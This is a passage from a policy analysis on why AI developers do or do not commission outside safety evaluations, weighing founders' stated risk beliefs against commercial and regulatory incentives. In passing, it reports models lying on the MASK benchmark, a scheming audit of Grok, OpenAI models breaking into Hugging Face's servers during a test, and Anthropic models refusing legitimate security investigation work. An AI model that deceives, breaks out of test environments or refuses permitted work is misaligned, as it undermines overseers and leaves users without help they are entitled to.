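Musk may trust his own theory of safety more than outside evaluators. He has stated that theory consistently since before xAI released its first model. Someone who took him seriously in 2023 could have predicted that xAI would put little effort into outside tests for loss of control.

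But the theory gives him a reason to test whether Grok is truthful. In xAI's own tests on MASK, Grok 4 lied 43% of the time and Grok 4.20 did so 27% of the time. The figure for Grok 4.5 was 0.67%, after xAI stopped counting obvious role-play as lying. That change may well be sensible, but a leader who relies on truthfulness for safety should want an outsider to check it. The theory also doesn't cover misuse, because a true answer about how to grow a virus is more dangerous than a false one. It therefore predicts few outside tests for scheming and many for biology. The Grok cards show nearly the reverse, with an outside audit of Grok 4.20 for scheming and no outside test focused on biology.

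Musk may also think that being in the race matters more than any one release. He said in July 2023 that he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause wasn't realistic, so xAI would build superintelligence. He had helped found OpenAI partly as a counterweight to Google, so this too was predictable. However, Anthropic's leaders also argue that safety-minded people should be at the frontier, and Anthropic uses outside testers. Anyone who explains the difference by leaders' beliefs has to add that xAI was further behind and lost more from each week of delay. That may be true, but any leader of xAI would have faced the same pressure, so the explanation now relies on incentives rather than Musk's beliefs.

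Musk could also suspect evaluators of being too close to his competitors, or of sharing the political bias he sees in those companies. He has sued OpenAI and often accuses rival companies of building "woke" models. But xAI took advice from SecureBio, which tests OpenAI's models, and reported giving outsiders a version of Grok 4 without its safeguards. A company that distrusted evaluators would be unlikely to do either. Distrust could have led Musk to choose testers he considered friendly, but this is hard to check because xAI has not named them.

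Another possible explanation is that Musk worries about future AI but considers current models harmless. The word "speculative" in xAI's framework fits this explanation, but his public statements don't. In March 2024 he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, and at the launch of Grok 4 he said the model was better than PhD level in every academic subject. Someone who knew only these statements would have expected him to test Grok 4 thoroughly.

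Musk's stated fear implies that he should test, unless he also thinks outsiders would almost certainly miss the danger or gives little weight to harm outside the company. His 20% is a forecast about AI in general, while the decision rule needs the chance of a hidden hazard in one model. If the 20% is spread evenly over 200 major models from all developers, p is 0.1% for each. With the earlier invented figures, where q is one in four and L is $2 billion, the first term is only $0.5 million, so a $10 million test isn't worth it even with $4 million of goodwill. But $2 billion is a plausible loss for a company, and Musk was talking about the end of humanity. If he valued avoiding the catastrophe at even $100 billion, the first term would be $25 million, more than the test's price.

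Musk may have come close to the first of these views. At the Grok 4 launch he said he would like to be alive to see advanced AI arrive even if it turned out badly. Together with his later remark to Patel about control, this sounds like resignation. If nobody can control a superintelligence, asking outsiders to test whether a model is controllable may seem pointless. But Musk had called for a referee in 2023 and backed SB 1047 in 2024, so this resignation would have been hard to predict. It also doesn't explain why he would skip tests for misuse, which are useful even if superintelligence is uncontrollable.

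### A late company with customers who want speed

The incentives account fits xAI more easily. The company started eight years after OpenAI and has been trying to catch up. In July 2026, Peers described it in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* as "late to the party" in both coding models and voice agents. It competes on price and speed. Grok 4.7 costs $2 per million input tokens, compared with $10 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

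In June 2026 Musk also announced plans to release a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). A test lasting the European code's 20 business days would take up nearly the whole month between releases. Grok 4.5 began its private trial at Musk's other companies only ten days before it came out.

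The schedule slipped anyway. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported that Grok 4.8 was still in training on 10 November, partly because engineers had rewritten the software that trains and runs it. So xAI can tolerate weeks of delay when it thinks the reason is good enough. Holding back a finished model may hurt xAI more, but outsiders can test early versions while training continues, as they did with Grok 4.20.

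Few customers seem to have pushed for outside tests. In the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI advertised "non-intrusive safeguards" and promised not to restrict any legitimate use, which should appeal to people tired of refusals. The US Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million five days after the company released Grok 4 without a system card. xAI's parent company also has a large source of AI income that doesn't depend on trust in Grok. According to a SpaceX filing quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

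A small safety staff also makes outside testing harder, because somebody has to set up access and respond to the findings. But xAI decides how large that staff is. Musk could afford a larger team, and on the beliefs account, a founder with his fears should have hired one.

The incentives account doesn't fully fit xAI either. Meta was also trying to catch up when it brought in outsiders for Muse Spark, so being behind doesn't fully explain xAI's thin testing record. A company that tests only for the rewards would also have little reason to keep its testers anonymous, since customers can't give it credit for tests they don't know about. If xAI's survey answer is accurate, it paid for more than five weeks of testing and then said nothing about it in July 2025, when the publicity would have helped most. Most likely, somebody at xAI wanted to know the results, or the testers insisted on confidentiality.

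### What survives of the beliefs account

xAI is strong evidence against the claim that a leader's concern is enough to produce thorough outside testing. Musk had a high estimate of the danger, control of the company and a record of asking for independent scrutiny. Whether he meant what he said is a separate problem, but if he didn't, stated beliefs are a poor guide to which companies will test.

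Leaders' beliefs could still help explain testing if we count how a leader thinks AI can be made safe as well as how much the leader fears it. Musk's hopes for a truth-seeking AI were a better guide to xAI's policies than his 20% risk estimate, though they didn't predict which tests xAI would choose.

The case also doesn't rule out that Musk's fears had some effect. DeepSeek and Mistral have disclosed no outside testing, while xAI has reported some for three versions of Grok. With the same late start and the same customers, xAI might have done even less under a founder who dismissed the idea of catastrophe.

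## Comparing nine developers

Meta, whose founder is fairly relaxed about AI catastrophe, named outside testers, while xAI, whose founder fears it, named none. The other seven companies in the July 2026 AI Safety Index might show whether outside testing correlates with leaders' concern or with incentives. Nine companies are too few to settle this, but counting them shows which companies the answer depends on.

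### What the leaders have said

A leader counts as "concerned" if he has repeatedly said in public that AI could kill huge numbers of people or escape human control, and "not concerned" if he has dismissed the idea. "Mixed" means he has done some of each, and "unclear" means he has said too little publicly to tell. Most of the statements below come from the Future of Life Institute's index, which collects leaders' remarks on extreme risks.

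Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, clearly believes that AI poses serious risks. In 2023 he warned Congress that AI could help people make biological weapons within two or three years, and he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%.

OpenAI's Sam Altman signed it too, but he has sounded less worried over time. In 2015 he said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world. In 2023 he asked the Senate for federal licensing and outside audits. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, and wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". OpenAI still describes the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic, so Altman counts as concerned, though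 less clearly than Amodei.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also signed the extinction statement. He has compared the risks of AI to climate change. He is particularly worried about models that deceive people, and he has encouraged the government security institutes to investigate deception. But Hassabis works for Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who said at a 2025 summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out.

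Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told Le Monde in February 2026 that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics". He suspects large companies of exaggerating the danger to win rules that would shut out smaller competitors. He is not concerned in the sense used here, but he does worry about AI's influence on how people think and vote, so paying outsiders to test for political manipulation would fit his views.

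The Chinese leaders are harder to label. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, rarely speaks in public, and Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so we can't infer much about his views from his silence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has made superintelligence a goal, but neither he nor the people who run Qwen, the company's family of models, have said much about catastrophic risk.

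Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Z.ai's chief scientist has talked about preparing for existential risks. But the company itself doesn't discuss extreme risks, and one signature is weak evidence, so Zhang's initial rating is "unclear".

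| Developer | Leader | Stated concern | US company with a closed flagship | Named outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei | Concerned | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Altman | Concerned | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis | Concerned | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Musk | Concerned | Yes | No |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Mixed | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | Mensch | Not concerned | No | No |
| DeepSeek | Liang | Unclear | No | No |
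| Z.ai | Zhang | Unclear | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Wu and the heads of Qwen | Unclear | No | No |

The incentive measure is whether the developer is a US company that doesn't offer its flagship model for download. US companies deal with American legislators, agencies and business customers, and a developer has more reason to test a closed model. The measure leaves out a lot, including how far a company is behind its competitors and who its customers are.

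### The count

Three of the four companies with leaders concerned about AI risk named outside testers, as did one of the other five. On the incentive measure, four of the five US companies with closed models named outside testers, and none of the other four companies did.

To see how easily chance could produce these results, imagine handing out four "named testers" labels at random among the nine companies. There are 126 ways to do it. The number of ways that match concern at least as well as the real record does is

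(4 × 5) + 1 = 21

because there are four ways to give labels to three of the four concerned leaders' companies, five ways to place the remaining label, and one way to give labels to all four. So chance alone would do at least this well 21 times in 126, or 17% of the time. To match the incentive measure this well, all four labels must go to the five US companies, which can happen in only five ways, or 4% of the time. Statisticians call this calculation Fisher's exact test.

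The results change if we include the anonymous testers that xAI has reported for some versions of Grok. By that count, five companies used outside testers. They include all four with concerned leaders and are the same five that meet the incentive measure. Five companies picked at random from the nine would include all four with concerned leaders 5 times in 126, and would be the five that meet the incentive measure once in 126.

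But anyone who counts xAI's anonymous testers should probably also count the ones Mistral mentioned in October 2026. Six companies would then be using outside testers. There are 84 ways to choose six of the nine developers, and the figures become 10 in 84 (12%) for concern and 4 in 84 (5%) for incentives.

### How much depends on the labels

The incentive measure does better each time, but the two measures classify only Meta differently, so the whole difference between 17% and 4% comes from that one company. Both measures put Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI in the favoured group, and Mistral and the three Chinese companies in the other. The December 2025 edition of the index can't be used to compare the measures. Meta's flagship was still the open-weight Llama 4, so both measures put the same four companies in the favoured group.

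The label for Meta is also debatable. It is based on the views of the man who controls the company, while Google DeepMind's is based on the views of the man who runs the laboratory. If both labels were based on whoever runs the AI work, the relevant leader at Meta would be Alexandr Wang, who has warned about superintelligence. If both were based on whoever has the final say, Pichai would replace Hassabis at Google DeepMind. The next table shows the results of these changes and a few others.

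| Measure | Named testers in the group expected to test | Named testers among the rest | Chance of a match at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern, as first labelled | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 21 in 126 (17%) |
| Concern, adding Z.ai | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 45 in 126 (36%) |
| Concern, with Pichai for Google | 2 of 3 | 2 of 6 | 51 in 126 (40%) |
| Concern, with Wang for Meta | 4 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 5 in 126 (4%) |
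| Concern, with Wang for Meta and adding Z.ai | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 15 in 126 (12%) |
| US company with a closed flagship | 4 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 5 in 126 (4%) |
| Closed flagship in any country | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 15 in 126 (12%) |

If Wang is counted as Meta's leader, concern about AI risk predicts outside testing exactly as well as the incentive measure does, because both measures pick out the same developers. If Pichai is counted as Google's leader, concern predicts it little better than chance. Neither choice is obviously wrong, since Zuckerberg and Pichai can overrule the people who run their laboratories, but those people are closer to the decision about which evaluators to invite.

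Much of the apparent support for both accounts comes from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, about which little is known. Their leaders' views are labelled "unclear", which the count groups with "not concerned". Without these companies, three of the four with concerned leaders named testers, as did one of the other two. A difference at least that large would arise by chance 60% of the time. The equivalent figure for the incentive measure rises to 33%.

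Support for safety laws might be a better sign of concern than speeches, since a law would burden the company. Amodei eventually gave cautious support to California's SB 1047, which Musk backed and the other three American developers opposed. Support for that bill is useless as a predictor of outside testing, since chance would do at least as well 72% of the time. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a later Illinois bill, SB 315, while a trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed it. For support of SB 315, the chance figure is 17%, the same as for the original labels. OpenAI's switch from opposing the first bill to endorsing the second is a reason not to rely on either measure.

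A more basic problem with the incentive measure is that it could easily have been chosen after seeing which developers had named testers. If someone tries ten unrelated measures, each with a 4% chance of matching this well by luck, the chance that at least one does is about one in three. Counting Google DeepMind as British, because its headquarters are in London, would also raise the incentive measure's chance of matching as well as it does by luck from 5 in 126 to 21 in 126.

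Whether a company returned the institute's survey predicts just as well whether it named testers. Four of the five companies that returned the survey named testers, and none of the four that didn't return it named any. The survey gives companies a place to name their testers but doesn't cause them to test their models, so the count partly measures how open the companies are.

The calculation also treats the companies as nine separate cases, but their histories are connected. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which Musk had helped start partly to counter Google, DeepMind's owner. The same small group of people brought a fear of AI to several American companies, so concern and location were likely to be correlated from the start. The incentive measure fits somewhat better, but we can't tell from the count whether incentives are why companies use outside testing.

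### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI lead the index. Amodei sounds more worried about AI risk than Altman, but Anthropic listed fewer outside testers. For Claude Opus 4.7, it listed only UK AISI, which tested the model's hacking ability and looked for signs of misalignment. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI listed five organisations that tested for dangerous capabilities and scheming, and said that two more, Gray Swan and FAR.AI, had tried to find universal jailbreaks. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained of Anthropic's "minimal external footprint".

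Some of this gap comes from the choice of model. Anthropic already had a stronger one, Mythos Preview, and had experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's hacking ability during training, so Opus 4.7 was less worrying. Anthropic also had eleven biology and chemistry experts probe the model, and it worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics on a test of biological design. The index doesn't list either effort under outside testing, although Anthropic doesn't own Dyno.

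The number of outside testers also depends on which evaluators are available. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because it was short of capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

A defender of the beliefs account could say that worried leaders build stronger safety teams, which leave less for outsiders to find. In the decision rule, p is the chance that a model has a hazard the company's own staff have missed. Suppose one leader thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has a hazard and employs a team that would catch half of hazards. Another thinks the chance is 4% and employs a team that would catch three-quarters. p is 1% for both, so the more worried leader has no more reason to invite outsiders.

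This explanation is reasonable for Anthropic, which has several large safety teams. But it makes leaders' beliefs less useful for predicting outside testing, because concern could then lead to either more or less of it. It also assumes that in-house staff and outsiders find the same problems. A company worried about its own blind spots would want outside testers even if its safety team were excellent.

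OpenAI may also have more to gain from being seen to test. Its president, Greg Brockman, co-founded the political group Leading the Future, which has raised more than $125 million and opposes "burdensome regulation", including compulsory safety testing before release. OpenAI says it doesn't fund such groups directly. The company tests a lot voluntarily while a senior executive campaigns against compulsory testing, which is what we would expect if it wanted to head off a law. However, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, which includes yearly audits, and this is some evidence against that reading.

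Altman's change of tone helps test the beliefs explanation because it happened within one company. OpenAI invited outside experts to test GPT-4 in 2023, when he was talking about extinction, and it still used many outside testers in 2026, after he had become more optimistic. If testing closely followed his stated concern, it should have shrunk. It could have continued because staff and contracts remained from the earlier period, which would be consistent with the beliefs explanation, or because the rewards for testing had grown.

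### Mistral

The Future of Life Institute says that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay frontier risk, and it found no public mention of outside testing for Mistral Large 3. This fits the view that leaders' beliefs explain which developers use outside testing, but incentives would also lead us to expect it, because Mistral releases its models' weights and has few of the reasons to test that American developers have.

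Mistral's customers seem to want access more than caution. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask above all for "business continuity", because they fear losing access to closed models. In June, for example, a US export order made Anthropic suspend two models for nearly three weeks. Outside safety testing would not reassure customers about that risk.

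Mistral also advertises that its models do work that others refuse. *Introducing Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to reproduce a real software flaw and then fix it. Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused. There is demand for such a model. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test in July, Hugging Face's team tried to investigate with Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work, and the team had to switch to an open model from Z.ai. If outside testers reported that Large 4 readily helps with hacking, the report might even help Mistral sell it.

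Yet Mistral did involve outsiders in testing Large 4. On 6 October 2026 it opened a preview to the public and said that cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and "state authorities" were attacking a version with reduced moderation and expanded hacking abilities. It released the weights on 29 October. Although the public could already use the model, tests before then could still have affected that irreversible decision.

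The value of these tests is hard to judge. Mistral didn't name the outside testers, and some may have been trying out a product they wanted to buy. Mistral also trained the model for three more weeks after the preview, and its score on one coding test rose from 28% to 41%. Anyone who tested an early copy therefore tested a weaker model than the one Mistral released.

Mistral's choice of testers fits the incentives explanation better than the beliefs one. It brought in governments and security companies, which are customers it wants, even though its chief executive, Mensch, thinks talk of catastrophe is mostly a distraction. But a sceptic can still take hacking seriously, since it is already happening. Tests for biological weapons would be more surprising, because Mensch has said there is little evidence of danger there.

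Mistral has signed the European code of practice, but signing doesn't by itself oblige it to use outside testers. That part of the code applies only to models with systemic risk, which EU law presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Mistral's announcement of Large 4 gives enough for a rough estimate. The usual rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

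Large 4 uses 49 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, so it would cross the threshold if trained on about 34 trillion tokens. That is a lot of text, but some other open models were trained on as much.

Large 4 probably falls under the duty, judging by the hardware Mistral used. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, which is about 40% of its maximum at the precision developers commonly use, the cluster would reach 10^25 operations in about a month. A company would probably train its largest model ever for longer than that. It is less clear whether the duty covers Large 3, which has 41 billion active parameters. Mistral trained it on 3,000 older chips, which would have needed about three months to reach the same total. Mistral may therefore not have broken any promise by naming no testers for Large 3.

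### Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia

The index leaves out three rich American companies that also build models. They could help distinguish between the two accounts, which imply different outcomes for a US company with a closed model and a leader who ignores catastrophic risk.

Amazon comes closest. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, talks about AI mostly in terms of customers, costs and jobs. Amazon released its first Nova models, which were closed, in December 2024, and its technical report credited outside specialists with testing them for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The incentive measure predicts this testing, but the concern measure doesn't. Adding Amazon to the count based on Nova would move concern from 17% to 26%, and incentives from 4% to about 2%. However, it would also mix a 2024 model with 2026 ones, and Amazon had promised the White House in 2023 to let outsiders test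 its models.

Amazon has since moved towards open weights. On 1 December it introduced Ergo, a model that customers can run on their own hardware and adapt with their own data (Amazon, 2026). Ergo ranked first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks that Amazon reported. It is unclear whether outsiders tested it for dangerous abilities. If they didn't, both accounts can explain why, since Jassy seldom mentions catastrophe and the weights are open. If they did, neither measure would have predicted it, though a wider version of the incentives account could explain the testing by Amazon's many business and government customers.

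Microsoft is hard to label for the same reason as Google. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, rarely talks about catastrophe. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote a book about containing dangerous technologies and has said that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape its makers' control. It is unclear whether outsiders test Microsoft's own MAI models before release. Microsoft has less reason than most developers to arrange such testing, because many of its products use OpenAI's models, which outsiders have already tested.

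Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has gone further than Jassy or Nadella, arguing that talk of AI doom is harmful. Nvidia's Nemotron models have open weights and help the company mainly by encouraging chip sales. Both accounts therefore predict little outside testing, but whether Nvidia does any is again unclear. Of the three companies, only Amazon adds anything to the comparison, and the clearest evidence about it is two years old.

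### The Chinese developers

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud named no outside testers in July, but they work under different rules. No binding national rule in China requires developers to assess risks such as biological weapons or loss of control. China does require companies to assess the security of public chatbots and register them with the authorities, and an officially voluntary national standard has become the usual way to comply. Officials have tested models as part of this process, largely to see how they answer political questions.

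A Chinese model may therefore have had an outside check before release without any of the testing that Apollo Research or SecureBio does. A company has little reason to advertise a check that all its domestic competitors must also pass. Chinese policy is starting to cover more serious dangers. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological and chemical weapons among the abilities to worry about, but the evaluation it would require mostly covers cyberattacks.

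Chinese developers also have fewer independent testing firms to hire. The best-known ones are American or British, although China has people who can do similar work, for example at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Sending an unreleased model to UK AISI or CAISI would mean showing it to a foreign government, which Beijing might not allow. A Chinese chief executive who worried about AI risk would therefore find outside testing harder to arrange than Amodei does.

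Z.ai is the most interesting of the three because Zhang signed the superintelligence statement. If he meant it, he is a second leader, after Musk, whose worry has not led to much outside testing. He also doesn't seem to have built the kind of staff that the beliefs account predicts. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its safety team has more than ten technical employees and works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks.

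However, Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey, and the institute considers it more transparent than the other two. All three companies face the same national laws and can choose from the same evaluators, so the difference could come from Z.ai's leaders. It could also come from a wish to win over foreign customers, who use Z.ai's open models. A better test would be to compare Z.ai with a Chinese company whose leader openly dismisses catastrophe, but Liang and the heads of Qwen have said too little to show whether they do.

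## Do testing choices move when government pressure moves?

The dates of events can sometimes show what came first, which a comparison of companies at one moment can't. Since 2023, government pressure on the big US developers has risen, eased and risen again, mostly under the same chief executives. If incentives determine whether developers use outside testing, its use should have risen and fallen with that pressure.

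### A promise in 2023 and a gap in 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic used an outside evaluator before the White House asked anyone to. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. That July, both companies joined Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection in promising the White House that they would do safety testing "carried out in part by independent experts". O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press pointed out that the promise didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to their word.

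Less than a year later, AI Lab Watch, a blog about safety practices at AI companies, found that almost no developers were using outside evaluators. METR seemed to have had no special access to any model since Claude 2. The blog listed "Currently nothing" for both Anthropic and OpenAI. The one recent exception was Google DeepMind, which had shared two Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including UK AISI. Both models had their safety training in place, one also had its filters on, and the groups couldn't retrain either model.

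The companies could reply that they had hired experts to attack their models, as the 2023 promise required. AI Lab Watch doesn't accept this as a substitute. By its rough estimate, such an expert spends 10 hours trying whatever comes to mind, while an evaluation team brings tests that took 10,000 hours to develop.

This gap is awkward for both accounts. Amodei and Altman had signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and in the year that followed their companies apparently did less outside testing than before. The White House had also just asked for more of it. The incentives account copes slightly better, because nobody lost anything by breaking the promise, and testing had costs. Anthropic said that working with METR had taken a lot of scientific and engineering support. (The blog was sceptical, since it couldn't see why giving someone ordinary access to a model should be so hard.)

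Testing picked up again in the summer of 2024. Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June. On 29 August, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

It is hard to find an earlier change of belief. OpenAI's staff had, if anything, become less worried on average, because Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two heads of its team for controlling superintelligence, had left in May. Leike complained publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety.

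Pressure had changed. California's legislature gave SB 1047, which included compulsory audits, final approval in the same week as the agreements. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Altman wrote on the day of the announcement that it was important for such testing to happen "at the national level". That looks like an attempt to head off a state law, but this motive can't fully explain the agreements, because Anthropic signed the same kind after giving the bill cautious support. A more mundane explanation fits both companies, which had no American government tester to sign with until the US institute was set up the previous winter.

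The events that followed are better evidence because government pressure eased. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 a month later. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to report their own safety test results to the government, and in June his administration removed "safety" from the institute's name. If OpenAI had been testing only to avoid SB 1047 or a federal rule, it could have started to cut back. Instead, it reported nine outside testers for GPT-5 that August, including the renamed institute.

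The incentives account can explain this only by pointing to other rewards, such as free expertise from government scientists, or to other threats. California was working on a new bill, New York's legislature had passed one, and the European Union had just published its code of practice. Still, OpenAI didn't stop in 2025, even though a company that cared only about Washington would have had an easy excuse to do so.

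### Compelling a test and compelling a statement

Among these rules, only the European code comes close to requiring developers to use outside testers. In its safety and security chapter, signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators examine each model that poses systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests.

A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the full assessment. The second is when the developer searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. Both exceptions are sensible, but a company that releases a slightly improved model every month could use the first one often.

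Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Microsoft and Amazon signed all three chapters of the EU's AI code of practice in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one that requires outside evaluators, and turned down the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai weren't on the list of signatories that August.

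Signing is voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed must show another way that it complies with the Act. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but doesn't require outsiders to do the work. By not signing, Meta therefore avoided a duty to use outside evaluators that xAI accepted.

American state laws mostly require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most heavily to developers with revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a framework that covers their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and summarise with each new frontier model how far third-party evaluators were involved. According to Ziosi, the idea behind the law is to trust companies to design their own safety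 practices, make them disclose the evidence, and give government bodies ways to verify it. New York's RAISE Act follows the same model.

| Rule | Starts | What a large developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter (signatories only) | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Use independent evaluators, unless an exception applies |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish how far third parties were involved |
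| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Hire an auditor every year to check compliance with its own safety framework |

SB 315 requires an outside auditor to check whether a developer follows its own framework, but it doesn't require the auditor to test the model. If the framework promises 50 biology tests before each release, the auditor can confirm that the company ran all 50 without running any tests itself. The law would lead to outside testing only if the developer chose to promise it in the framework.

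After a disclosure law takes effect, a longer list of testers may reflect more disclosure rather than more testing. SB 53 took effect between the two editions of the AI Safety Index, and Google DeepMind and Meta both began naming their testers in the same period. The law doesn't require companies to name testers, so it can't fully explain either change. It could still have encouraged testing, because a company that has to report on its use of third-party evaluators may not want to report that it used none.

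A duty to test should have a clearer effect on testing choices, and there is weak evidence of one. Mistral named no outside testers for Large 3 but reported some for Large 4 in October 2026, two months after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. xAI had disclosed outside testers for only some versions of Grok, and it disclosed them again for Grok 4.6 in August, the month fines became possible.

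That is roughly what the incentives account predicts, since neither company changed its leader. But the evidence comes from a handful of releases. The exceptions may have covered some versions of Grok, the code's testing duty may not have applied to Large 3, and the US government was pressuring xAI in the same months.

### Washington asks again

In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models for national-security evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government on testing before release. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays both points from a New York Times report.

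Hassabis and Musk had long been worried about AI, while Microsoft's Nadella had said little about catastrophe, and none of them is known to have changed his mind that spring. To see how unlikely it is that three private decisions would coincide, suppose each company was going to sign in some random month between September 2024, just after the first US agreements, and May 2026. That is 21 months. Whichever month the first company picks, the chance that the other two pick the same one is

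(1/21) × (1/21) = 1/441

or about 0.2%. The real decisions weren't random, of course, and the government may have timed the signatures to suit itself. But that is the point: something outside the three companies probably set the date.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The three agreements came before the order, so it could have prompted them only if the companies knew it was coming. They may well have known, because a White House that wants a voluntary programme to succeed has good reason to recruit participants in advance.

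Stanciuc calls the reviews voluntary "at least in name". Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. Anthropic had been one of the first companies to let the government test its models, so cooperation evidently didn't protect it. Other developers could conclude either that they shouldn't annoy a department that can take their products off the market, or that they shouldn't show it their unreleased models.

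The government finished its testing framework at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes tests that measure only how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and companies are again free to decline them. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House went through the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but wouldn't release it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on the delay.

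Companies that took part in secret tests probably weren't doing it mainly for ordinary customers, because a hospital or a bank can't reward a developer for passing a test whose contents it can't see. But the government can reward them. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that companies in confidential safety talks were offering proposals in the hope of keeping their federal contracts. This is unusually direct evidence for the incentives account, although it concerns safety measures in general and not testing alone. An executive frightened by AI risk might also like a confidential test, because it lets government hackers look for dangerous abilities without telling criminals what they found.

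By November, the centre had been renamed CAISSI and its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which describes concerns about the centre's independence. The closer the testers are to the president's staff, the more political goodwill a developer can earn by letting them test its models, and the harder it is to read participation as a sign that the company wants an independent opinion.

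### Meta says it hopes to sign

Meta was missing from the list. On 23 June the New York Times reported that it was the only major US developer that hadn't agreed to federal review, and that officials had been pressing it by email. *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) described tense negotiations between Meta's policy team and the Commerce Department. Meta's public answer was friendly, and a headline quoted the company as saying "We hope to sign the agreement soon" (Hale, 2026).

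It is unclear whether Meta ever signed, or whether government testers saw Muse Spark 1.1 before its release in July or Muse Wonder before its release in October. Meta's quick reply suggests that publicity affected what the company was willing to say, but saying it hoped to sign did not commit it to anything.

If incentives alone explained who signed, Meta should have signed at about the same time as Google, since it faced the same White House and had as much to lose from a hostile one. The beliefs account gets slight support from the fact that, among the five US developers in the AI Safety Index, Meta was both the only holdout and the only one whose leader isn't clearly worried about catastrophe. With one holdout among five companies, that match would happen by chance one time in five. Microsoft doesn't fit the pattern, because it signed even though Nadella isn't known for such worries either.

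But a leader who sees little danger should be reluctant to use any outside tester, and Meta had just used Apollo Research and Irregular to test Muse Spark. Meta's reluctance therefore probably wasn't about outside testing in general.

The two kinds of tester differ in who controls the results. A developer chooses its commissioned evaluators and agrees the terms with them. A government tester works for the state that writes the rules, and in June that state had just shown that it could have a model withdrawn. This matters more to a company that wants to publish a model's weights, because an official who dislikes the test results can object effectively only before release. Meta released an open-weight model four months later.

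One incentives explanation for Meta is that R was about the same as for its competitors and C was higher, but nobody offered this explanation beforehand. Someone who knew in April only that Meta was using private evaluators would probably have guessed that it would accept government ones too. Kuo's article also ties the pressure on Meta to a wider dispute over defence, and the delay may just have been due to lawyers arguing about terms.

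### Zuckerberg's pledge

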